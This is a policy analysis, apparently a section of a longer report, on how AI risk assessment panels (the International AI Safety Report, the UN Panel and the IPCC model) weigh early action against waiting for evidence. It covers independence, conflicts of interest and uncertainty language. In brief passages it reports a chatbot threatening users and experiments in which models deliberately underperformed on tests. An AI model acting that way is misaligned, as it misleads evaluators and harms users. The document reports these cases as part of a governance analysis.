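The UN Panel's version is less balanced. According to Xinhua, the Panel says that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act". This covers the danger of waiting but not the danger of acting too soon. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further at the launch of the Panel's preliminary report. He said that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay. He holds a political office and is free to say this, but ministers should recognise that his call for speed is a policy position, even though he made it while presenting a scientific report.

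Neither panel tells a government how to weigh one danger against the other. Simple arithmetic shows what that decision depends on but can't settle it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a rule against a possible danger from AI. It can adopt the rule now, or wait a year for research that will show whether the danger is serious. The example needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is serious.
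- C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that people lose because of it.
- L is the total harm if the danger is serious and the government never acts.
- d is the share of that harm that people suffer during the year's wait.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the rule works perfectly from the day it starts. Acting now costs C, whether or not the danger is serious. If the government waits, it pays nothing when the danger is not serious. When the danger is serious, people suffer the harm dL during the year, and the government then pays C to prevent the rest. The average cost of waiting is therefore p(C + dL).

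Waiting is the better choice when p(C + dL) is less than C, or equivalently, when pdL is less than (1 − p)C. Here pdL is the harm the government should expect during the year, and (1 − p)C is the amount it should expect to save by not adopting a needless rule.

Suppose a danger has a one in ten chance of being serious (p = 0.1), a rule to prevent it costs 1 unit, and the possible harm is 50 units. If a tenth of the harm would occur during a year of waiting (d = 0.1), the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the government should wait. If three tenths would occur (d = 0.3), the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 + 15) = 1.6, and the government should act now. Acting now becomes the better choice when d exceeds 0.18. Two governments that agree on the probability, the cost of the rule and the size of the harm can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree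 about how quickly the harm would occur.

An assessment could in principle help with p, d and the factual part of L, such as how many people an attack might injure. In practice the help is limited. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers lack evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging risks, which correspond roughly to L, p and d.

The probability also depends partly on politics. The 2024 interim report traces many disagreements about future risks to different expectations of what society will do to limit them. Some experts reject such estimates entirely. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check it against. (Both contributed to the 2026 report, Narayanan as a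 senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.)

A minister who agrees with them can instead ask how unlikely the danger would have to be before waiting made sense. With the numbers above and d = 0.3, waiting makes sense if the probability is below one in sixteen, or about 6%. Judging whether the danger is more or less likely than that may be easier than estimating its exact probability.

Putting costs (C) and harms (L) on the same scale is a political task. Economists can estimate what a rule would cost companies, and epidemiologists can estimate how many people might die in an outbreak, but neither can say how much a government should spend to prevent one death. The costs and harms also fall on different people. A company pays for extra testing, while the victim of a fake intimate image may never have used its product. Using averages for the comparison is also a choice, since a government may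 reasonably pay more than the average would justify to rule out a disaster.

The calculation so far has assumed that the year's research settles the question. If it settles nothing and the government then adopts the rule anyway, it has paid the full cost and people have also suffered a year of possible harm:

| Share of harm during the year | Act now | Wait, and research settles the question | Wait, research settles nothing, then act |
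|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| d = 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In this model, the only benefit of waiting is what the government learns. If the research has probability q of settling the question, waiting is better only when pdL is less than q(1 − p)C. At d = 0.1, q must be above about 56%. A minister who hears that "we need more evidence" should therefore ask which study would provide it, when the results will arrive, and what happens if they are inconclusive. An expert panel is well placed to answer. The 2026 report's passages on missing evidence are a start, although a list of open questions doesn't show which ones researchers could answer within a year.

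### When calls for evidence serve delay

Casper and colleagues argue that people can use demands for evidence to avoid acting. They quote members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, because there was "little scientific evidence" that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which words came from the lawmakers and which came from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

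They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on its tenth launch after nine successful flights. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

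The comparison with tobacco is limited because the historical cases Casper and colleagues use (tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change) all involved a real danger. They don't show how often a demand for more evidence spared a country a useless rule. They do show that an industry can abuse such a demand, but a legislator still has to judge each one on its merits. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

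Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. When evidence is thin, it may be right to postpone a ban, but the lack of evidence is a reason to introduce rules that produce more of it. They list 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, incident reports, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the UK had adopted only one, a national AI institute.

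The worked example shows why such rules can be worthwhile. Suppose that without them a year's research has only a 40% chance of settling the question. At d = 0.1, waiting then costs 1.14 on average, so acting now is better. If a reporting rule that costs 0.05 raises the chance to 80%, waiting costs 0.83 on average, including the rule, and becomes the better choice. A government that sincerely wants to wait for evidence should therefore want the reporting rule, and an industry group that asks for evidence but opposes the rule should explain why.

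Casper and colleagues may understate the burden when they call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". Independent risk assessments cost more than filling in a form, and small companies would find them hardest to afford. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the information could lead to stricter regulation later, but reply that this would happen only if policymakers found it persuasive.

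In their article, Bommasani and 16 others ask for strong evidence before "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Both groups want incident reporting and better monitoring, but they disagree, mainly over whether regulators should require them. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 writers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

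### Rules that are hard to undo

Acting early can also go wrong. The 2026 report gives the example of rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Some governments use a training compute threshold to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But developers have since found ways to improve a model's answers by having it do more calculation each time someone uses it, so a model could stay under the threshold and still be more capable than one above it.

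The worked example assumed that the early rule would always work. Suppose it has a one in five chance of failing and cannot be replaced once it is law, while a rule written a year later would work. Acting now then costs 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 2. Waiting is better even at d = 0.3, where it costs 1.6. But if the government can replace a failed rule after a year, acting now costs only 1.32 and is better again. How easily a legislature can correct its mistakes may therefore matter as much as how soon it acts.

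*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that policymakers build in ways to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules, arguing that a badly placed threshold mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used one to restrict what companies may release.

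Recommendations like these are useful to a legislator, and the writers of the International AI Safety Report could not make them. They can report that compute thresholds are losing some of their value, and a reader then has to work out that the next AI law needs a review clause. (Bengio makes policy recommendations elsewhere, in his own name.)

### If-then rules

Another way to soften the choice is to decide now what will happen if a particular warning sign appears. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a finding that a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then has to add stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains that such commitments "partially escape" the need for prediction, because they fix who acts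 and how without anyone having to know when action will be needed.

In the worked example, an if-then rule means waiting, but with a shorter delay. If the government agrees on the response in advance, so that only a twentieth of the harm occurs before the response takes effect, the average cost falls to 0.1 × (1 + 2.5) = 0.35, far below the cost of acting now. This assumes that the warning sign always appears when the danger is serious. If tests miss it in one serious case out of five, and the full harm follows each time, the average cost rises to 1.28 and acting now is better. The two options cost the same when tests miss about one serious case in seven.

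Nobody knows how often AI tests miss dangerous capabilities, but there are reasons to fear that they do. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse on a test than they could have done, and they warn that tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour in real use. Some companies responded in 2025 by adding safeguards to models when they could not rule out dangerous capabilities, even though no test had shown that the models had them. This lowers the chance of a miss but leads to more false alarms.

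The thresholds for action are often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help towards a biological weapon) identify the right worry but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no universally accepted set of thresholds, although the 2024 Seoul summit made defining them a goal. Companies therefore set their own. In the versions of the company policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI would add safeguards to a model it rated "High" risk, while Meta would not release a model with the same label.

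Research can make a threshold more precise, for instance by measuring how much a model improves a novice's laboratory work, but it can't determine how much improvement is too much. An if-then rule therefore still needs a political judgement, though politicians can make it calmly in advance rather than during a crisis.

Most of these commitments are voluntary so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, and they describe outside checks on the current ones as limited. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that states should have the power to harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments. That would turn a company's promise into regulation, which legislators would have to pass before the warning sign appeared.

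## Independence from governments, and their endorsement

A legislator who writes a panel's warning sign into law has to trust that no government or company shaped the panel's findings to suit itself. The panels all describe themselves as independent, but the word can refer to four separate matters:

- who pays for the work
- who appoints the people who do it
- who controls the final text
- what interests the authors hold, such as a job at an AI company

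A panel can be independent in one respect and not in another. A government might pay for a whole report without being able to change its text. Scientists might have complete control over what a report says while being employed by the companies they assess.

Endorsement is a different thing again. A government endorses a report when it lets its name stand behind the findings, and it does so more readily if it had some control over them. That makes it hard for a panel to have both full independence and strong endorsement. The International AI Safety Report, the IPCC and the UN Panel have each struck a different balance:

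| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Mostly one government, the UK | Scientists volunteer their time | UN staff, three governments and a private fund |
| Appointment | The UK chose the Chair, who chooses the writers | Governments appoint the leadership | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Control of the text | The Chair and writers | Scientists for the chapters, governments for the summary | The Panel's members |
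| Authors' interests | No writer lists a large AI company as an employer | Authors disclose interests in confidence to a committee | Members must disclose interests, and four work for US technology companies |

### Britain and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on the British government, which commissioned it and supplies part of the secretariat. Under procedures the government published in 2024, the first report was also Crown copyright, so the British state owned the text. This ownership gave ministers no power over the wording, because the same procedures reserved that power for the Chair.

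British officials could also influence a draft through the secretariat. Under the procedures, it advises the Chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the report suit policy readers. It also collects comments from the governments' nominees and coordinates the edits that follow. Condensing thirty sets of comments gives it some say in which ones get attention. These roles make influence possible but don't show that it has occurred, and the Chair is free to ignore the advice.

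Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Britain established these rules "unilaterally", but the UK government describes them as agreed by the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. Both could be true if Britain wrote the rules and the Chair and panel accepted them. Either way, the rules are public, so anyone can see who decides what.

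The rules are weakest on the authors' interests. They call for openness about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", but don't specify when someone with a conflict of interest should step aside. The main protection is that AI companies only review drafts, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion to reject the companies' requests. Company reviewers can correct mistakes, but they can also argue against findings that would hurt sales. Unless the writers publish the comments and their replies, readers can't tell which happened.

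Dependence on one government also puts the future of the series at risk. If a British government lost interest before the participating countries agreed on a long-term host, the report would quickly need new staff and money.

### What line-by-line approval buys

The IPCC gives governments far more control, but only over the summary for policymakers. Scientists remain responsible for the chapters. According to Pouget and colleagues, 195 governments must approve the summary. The governments decide by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence if it keeps objecting.

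In return, governments find it hard to disown the text. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, write that negotiators in UN climate talks usually don't question the summary's view. A delegate who did would have to explain why their own government had accepted the wording earlier. Pouget and colleagues see value in the meetings themselves, because the officials who argue over the summary also take part in other negotiations and make policy at home.

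Much depends on the summary, which governments have negotiated, because it is the only part most politicians will ever see. More than 700 selected authors worked on the assessment that the IPCC completed in 2023. Buck and colleagues put its full length at about 8,000 pages, and the summary of its final volume at 34.

The procedure takes time and may reduce accuracy. Pouget and colleagues report accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. (The next section discusses whether consensus makes a panel understate risks.) Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

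The delay alone might make the IPCC's process unworkable for AI. At that pace, an assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would come out in late 2028 or late 2029, and its summary would describe systems that few people still used.

The veto would also let governments delay findings they dislike. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Under the IPCC's rules, either country could hold up that sentence until the wording suited it. Either could also hold up the finding that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, which is awkward for any government that wants to sell such agents abroad.

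### How states set up the UN Panel

When UN members negotiated the Panel's design in 2025, they disagreed about how close governments should be to it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel for giving administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

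The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke says they adopted a vague text out of political expediency. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) has no rules on how to draft a report or what to do when members disagree. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets such rules, but the UN Panel has to write its own.

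The resolution lets the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but gives governments no right to approve a report.

#### The vote on the members

Governments had more say over appointments. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General put forward his 40 names, according to the Inquirer. He called the review independent, though all three UN bodies work on AI policy, and Oweke says UN agencies compete for mandates in this area.

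The General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

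States voted on all 40 names together, so a state that objected to one person could not vote against that person alone. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

The United States objected to the Panel itself. Its representative called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to regulate or stifle AI. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

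The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which doesn't let the Panel regulate anything or even recommend a regulation. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the United Nations lists the criteria in its FAQ, which include expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them.

Two Americans sit on the Panel despite their government's vote. Vipin Kumar is a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer is a linguist who has retired from the University of Colorado.

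#### Money, staff and interests

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", meaning with staff and budgets the UN already had. It also encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions were made public. In the Panel's preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. If that is literally true, a few donors could stop the Panel's work by withdrawing their support.

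The members seem to control the text. According to the preliminary report, they had full discretion over its content, and each has formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, which should include employers. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university only for administration.

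The rest of the support comes from closer to the UN's political side. Oweke writes that states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. Several agencies contribute staff, but that office coordinates them, and its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, is the secretariat's coordinator.

States also have one indirect way to influence the Panel. The resolution allows the General Assembly to decide on the Panel's future during a wider review of digital policy in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in May 2027. Although governments cannot edit the report, members who want the Panel to survive have a reason to avoid offending too many governments in it.

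The conflict-of-interest rules grew stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests (United Nations, 2025). The final resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. But it doesn't require the UN to publish what members disclose, and it has no rule for when a member should stay out of a discussion.

Oweke counts four Panel members whose main job is at a large US technology company, which is twice the number of American members. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This stops a single company from dominating the Panel but does not limit the industry's total share.

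In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a stricter rule, under which no one who currently works for a company or government, or is paid substantially by one as a consultant, could sit on the committee that writes the main report. They would have allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group, and a separate council where companies could comment on drafts, because industry staff know things about AI systems that outsiders don't.

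### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued on the website Tech Policy Press that it had not shown the Panel to be independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they object that readers have to take its independence on trust.

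They point out that the report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and doesn't separate money from help in kind. A reader can't tell whether one donor paid for nearly everything. The report also contains no declarations of the members' interests and no account of how the Panel settles its disagreements. (Tucker and colleagues disclose interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.)

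Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether states filter the Panel's reports as governments filter the IPCC's summaries, but the UN resolution includes no such step. The UN's FAQ, written before the criticism appeared, says only that members must disclose their interests. Disclosure helps the officials who receive the forms, but not a national legislator who wants to know which members have a stake in the companies under discussion.

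Other scientific bodies handle this in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN Panel's resolution provides for neither publication nor such a committee, and only the missing committee falls short of the IPCC's standard. Tucker and colleagues ask for both published declarations and a committee with rules on when a member must withdraw.

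On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative had already urged the new members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing. The members had a fair excuse in July, because they had little time. They first met on 3 March, and Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to a UN transcript. They won't have that excuse for the 2027 report.

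Tucker and colleagues also question the report's choice of topics. They think it gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and note that some of the Panel's best-known members research these subjects. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but want the Panel to explain how it ranked its subjects. The report does have sections on human rights, children, farming and the environment, so the dispute is about emphasis. A published method would let readers judge whether that emphasis came from the evidence or from the members' research interests.

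Tucker and colleagues are partly right about sources. The report warns that developers often assess their own systems, yet its claims about AI's abilities rest largely on what they call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Its references on the pace of progress include work by METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that don't build frontier models, so the Panel is not simply repeating companies' claims. But they also include a statement meant to impress investors, which OpenAI issued with a funding round.

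Some of the remedies are up to the states and the UN, not the Panel. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to one piece of work, and they want the scientific work clearly separated from the secretariat. A government that complains about the Panel's independence could start by offering money without conditions.

### The United States and the 2026 report

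The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report, which named the US Department of Commerce among the participants. The US government commented on earlier versions of the second report but declined to sign the final one. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out in February 2026. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why.

The US government may have disliked something in the report, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

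The vote on the UN Panel, nine days after the report's publication, fits the second explanation. American diplomats spoke about sovereignty and the UN's mandate and did not dispute any scientific finding. But they were discussing a UN body, which the International AI Safety Report is not. The US government's comments on drafts suggest that somebody in it cared about the content, though technical staff might have sent them before anyone senior had decided whether to take part. None of this establishes why the US refused, so confidently citing the refusal as a verdict on the report's science is guesswork.

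Ireland's nominee stayed on the advisory panel for the 2024 interim report and recorded a brief dissent, quoted by Pouget and colleagues, that the general tone was "excessively negative". Readers can weigh that objection against the text, but they can't tell from the American refusal which sentence, if any, the US government disputes.

The refusal changed little in the report itself. The writers didn't need any government's consent to publish, and American companies still reviewed the draft. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

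The larger loss is probably inside the United States, which has the most leading AI developers but now has no nominee to promote the findings at home. A member of Congress who quotes the report can expect to hear that the administration declined to support it. The loss also affects other governments, which can no longer present the report as common ground between the United States and China when they ask American companies to act on it, though China still takes part.

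Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States would have had to block the findings sentence by sentence, in front of the other delegations, to avoid being associated with them. It might have done so, and then there would have been no summary, or a much weaker one. Because the International AI Safety Report gives governments so little power over the text, the United States lost very little by leaving, and its departure did very little damage to the report.

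### Two reports instead of one

Requiring governments to approve a report gives it political backing but makes it slower and less independent. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel can publish every year because no government has to approve the text. For the same reason, no government has committed itself to their findings, whereas governments do commit themselves to the IPCC's.

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on this problem. The paper by Pouget and colleagues came out of it the following month, and its main conclusion was that no single body could do everything. They proposed two reports:

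1. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years. Governments would help to write it, much as they do at the IPCC, so that they would accept the result.
2. A separate body would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments might do no more than endorse the list of questions.

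The UN could then draw on the scientists' report for technical depth, and the scientists would gain influence from their link with the UN. Pouget and colleagues suggested a formal agreement between the two, with shared advisers and joint events, but warned against tying them too closely. The faster report would lose its purpose if it had to wait for the slower one or match its conclusions.

The independent report would also need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues assessed three candidates and found none of them ideal. The OECD has a strong record of producing yearly technical reports, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries and do not include China. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, scored well on independence and inclusiveness, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects. The network of AI safety institutes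 had expertise but few members. Pouget and colleagues rated it as strong at withstanding political disputes because this small group was on friendly terms, but that looks optimistic now that the United States, one of its leading members, has declined to back the report.

Only part of the plan happened. There are now two reports, one broad and one narrow. Scientists control the narrow one, but it has no permanent host. Pouget and colleagues had suggested keeping the British arrangement as a stopgap, and that arrangement was still in place for the 2026 edition. The clearest link between the two bodies is the people who serve on both, especially Bengio.

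The UN created a panel of scientists who publish every year without government approval, which is almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues recommended. Of the older models they describe, the closest to this panel is the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve. They thought that model suited radiation, where the science is fairly stable, but would work less well for AI. They warned that a UN process led by scientists might dilute attention to AI's risks and still fail to win the political acceptance that the UN can offer.

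The first half of that warning has not come true so far. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. The second half is harder to judge. The 117-to-two vote gave the Panel's members a mandate from far more countries than the 29 that nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report. But those governments voted for a list of people, months before the Panel had any findings to accept or reject.

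In their 2024 paper, Pouget and colleagues named the United States and Britain as countries that might object if a broader report included too little about risk. They did not foresee that by 2026 US diplomats would be objecting that the UN might stifle AI.

The Panel's co-chairs hope that neutrality can win it some of the acceptance that the IPCC gets through negotiation. At the launch, Ressa said that avoiding recommendations makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". That may make the report more acceptable to officials who want to use it quietly. The United States still voted against the Panel, knowing that it could not make recommendations.

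A minister who wants a text that other governments have accepted sentence by sentence can't get one from either the International AI Safety Report or the UN Panel. The General Assembly could add an approval step for the Panel's summary when it reviews the Panel. This would slow the UN report, but the delay would matter less than in 2024 because two bodies now publish quickly. That depends on the International AI Safety Report keeping its staff and funding.

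## How the reports express uncertainty and disagreement

No government endorses the wording of the International AI Safety Report or the UN Panel's report, so readers depend on the writers to state their confidence in each finding. A reader without technical training can easily miss that findings may be uncertain for several reasons.

Sometimes researchers have studied a question and have only a rough answer. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms make AI training about three times as efficient each year, but the data fit anything from twofold to sixfold. That range matters because the gains compound. Over three years, twofold progress cuts the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 8, and sixfold progress by a factor of 216. (They also write that progress at the top of the range could cut it by 10 to 100 times by 2030. At sixfold a year, developers would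 pass 100 in under three years, so that figure looks too low.)

Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events.

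Sometimes nobody has done the research. The United Nations reports that its Panel found over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, but only thin evidence of how well they work. A minister who hears that "there is no evidence this rule works" may conclude that the rule has failed, when it may be untested.

An official with a rough estimate should leave a margin for error. When experts disagree, it helps to ask which assumption divides them. When there are no studies, someone may need to fund one.

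Two findings can also differ without anyone disagreeing. The UN Panel cites research in which employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. According to the Panel, the same technology can have different results in countries with different institutions. Either finding, even if quoted accurately, could therefore mislead a legislator in a third country.

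### Calibrated language at the IPCC

The IPCC has tried to standardise how its authors express doubt. Its calibrated language ties ordinary words to fixed ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

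Authors use a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, to show how far readers can trust a finding. They choose a level based on how much good evidence there is and how well experts agree about it. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so an author can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

The confidence scale partly separates thin evidence from disagreement, because authors are supposed to assess each before combining them. But the final label can hide the difference. "Medium confidence" might mean a few studies that everyone accepts or many studies that experts interpret differently.

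Bommasani sees calibrated terms as one way for the IPCC to report disagreement without forcing a consensus. IPCC authors argue until they agree or establish that they can't, rather than vote. They may also set out rival interpretations in the text.

The scale works only if readers understand the words as the authors do, and experiments suggest that many don't. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues, volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their answers tended towards the middle, with "very likely" taken to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better.

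Budescu and a larger team repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Their results, published in 2014, showed the same pattern throughout. Adding numbers brought readers closer to the intended meaning, though many still missed it, and reduced the differences between languages. This is relevant to any report that thirty governments will read, many of them in translation.

The participants were members of the public, and officials who handle risk assessments every week might do better, but a minister could still make the same error. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 65% will mistake a near-certainty for an open question.

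### What the AI reports do instead

The International AI Safety Report appears to have no such scale, although it often uses the same words. In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", and that protective measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". A reader can't tell whether "likely" means 70% or 99% in any of these claims. The second estimates a current figure that better surveys could settle, and the third is close to certain, since AI incidents already happen.

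The word "may" is even less informative. In its executive summary, the UN Panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That sentence would be true whether the chance was 1% or 60%.

There are good reasons for avoiding numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how American engineers estimated the chance of a nuclear accident in 1975. They broke a disaster down into smaller failures, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake, gave each a probability and combined them. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything, and experts disagree about which disasters are possible and how probable each one is. Writers on catastrophic risk have therefore mostly conveyed their uncertainty by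 describing several scenarios.

This is an argument against putting a probability on everything, but the writers could still use a confidence scale, which requires no probabilities. They could assign high confidence to the finding that AI models match experts on written tests of biology, and low confidence to any estimate of how much the models help a novice in a laboratory. A busy official would see at once that the second claim is weaker. Choosing the labels would take time, and the writers would argue about them, but the arguments would probably improve the text.

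For now, the most useful substitute is the passage on missing evidence in each section of the International AI Safety Report. In the section on future capabilities, for example, the report warns that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities, and that even a correct forecast of test scores would leave the real-world effects highly uncertain. The UN Panel also lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effect on jobs and on the economy as a whole. These passages identify absent or weak research quite well, but they are less helpful for comparing two findings that both have some support. The asterisks that mark industry sources show only where a claim came from.

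### Forecasts and scenarios

The 2026 edition does contain some probabilities, mostly in forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI models a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. A reader who skims this could easily confuse the probability (50%) with the scores (55% and 75%).

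A 50% forecast means the experts thought the result about as likely to come after the forecast date as before it. It came before, and by mid-2026 the United Nations had reported a best score of 88% on a set of FrontierMath problems that seems to be at least as hard. One miss doesn't discredit a method, but it is a reason not to treat the experts' middle estimate as a safe date to plan around.

Conditional forecasts can be more useful to a government than plain ones. Bengio and colleagues report that the forecasters who doubted a sudden acceleration raised their estimate from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. Officials can't check either estimate directly, but they can watch for news of AI completing such projects and review their plans if it appears.

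For the longer term, the report relies on four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed:

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably and with close supervision | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
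| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks that take a person a month, with only general direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work, and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but doesn't say how probable each one is. Nothing in the analysis supports giving each a one in four chance or assuming that the truth must lie in the middle, though readers may do either because the scenarios appear side by side. The historical comparisons show that technologies have followed each path before, but they can't show which one AI will follow.

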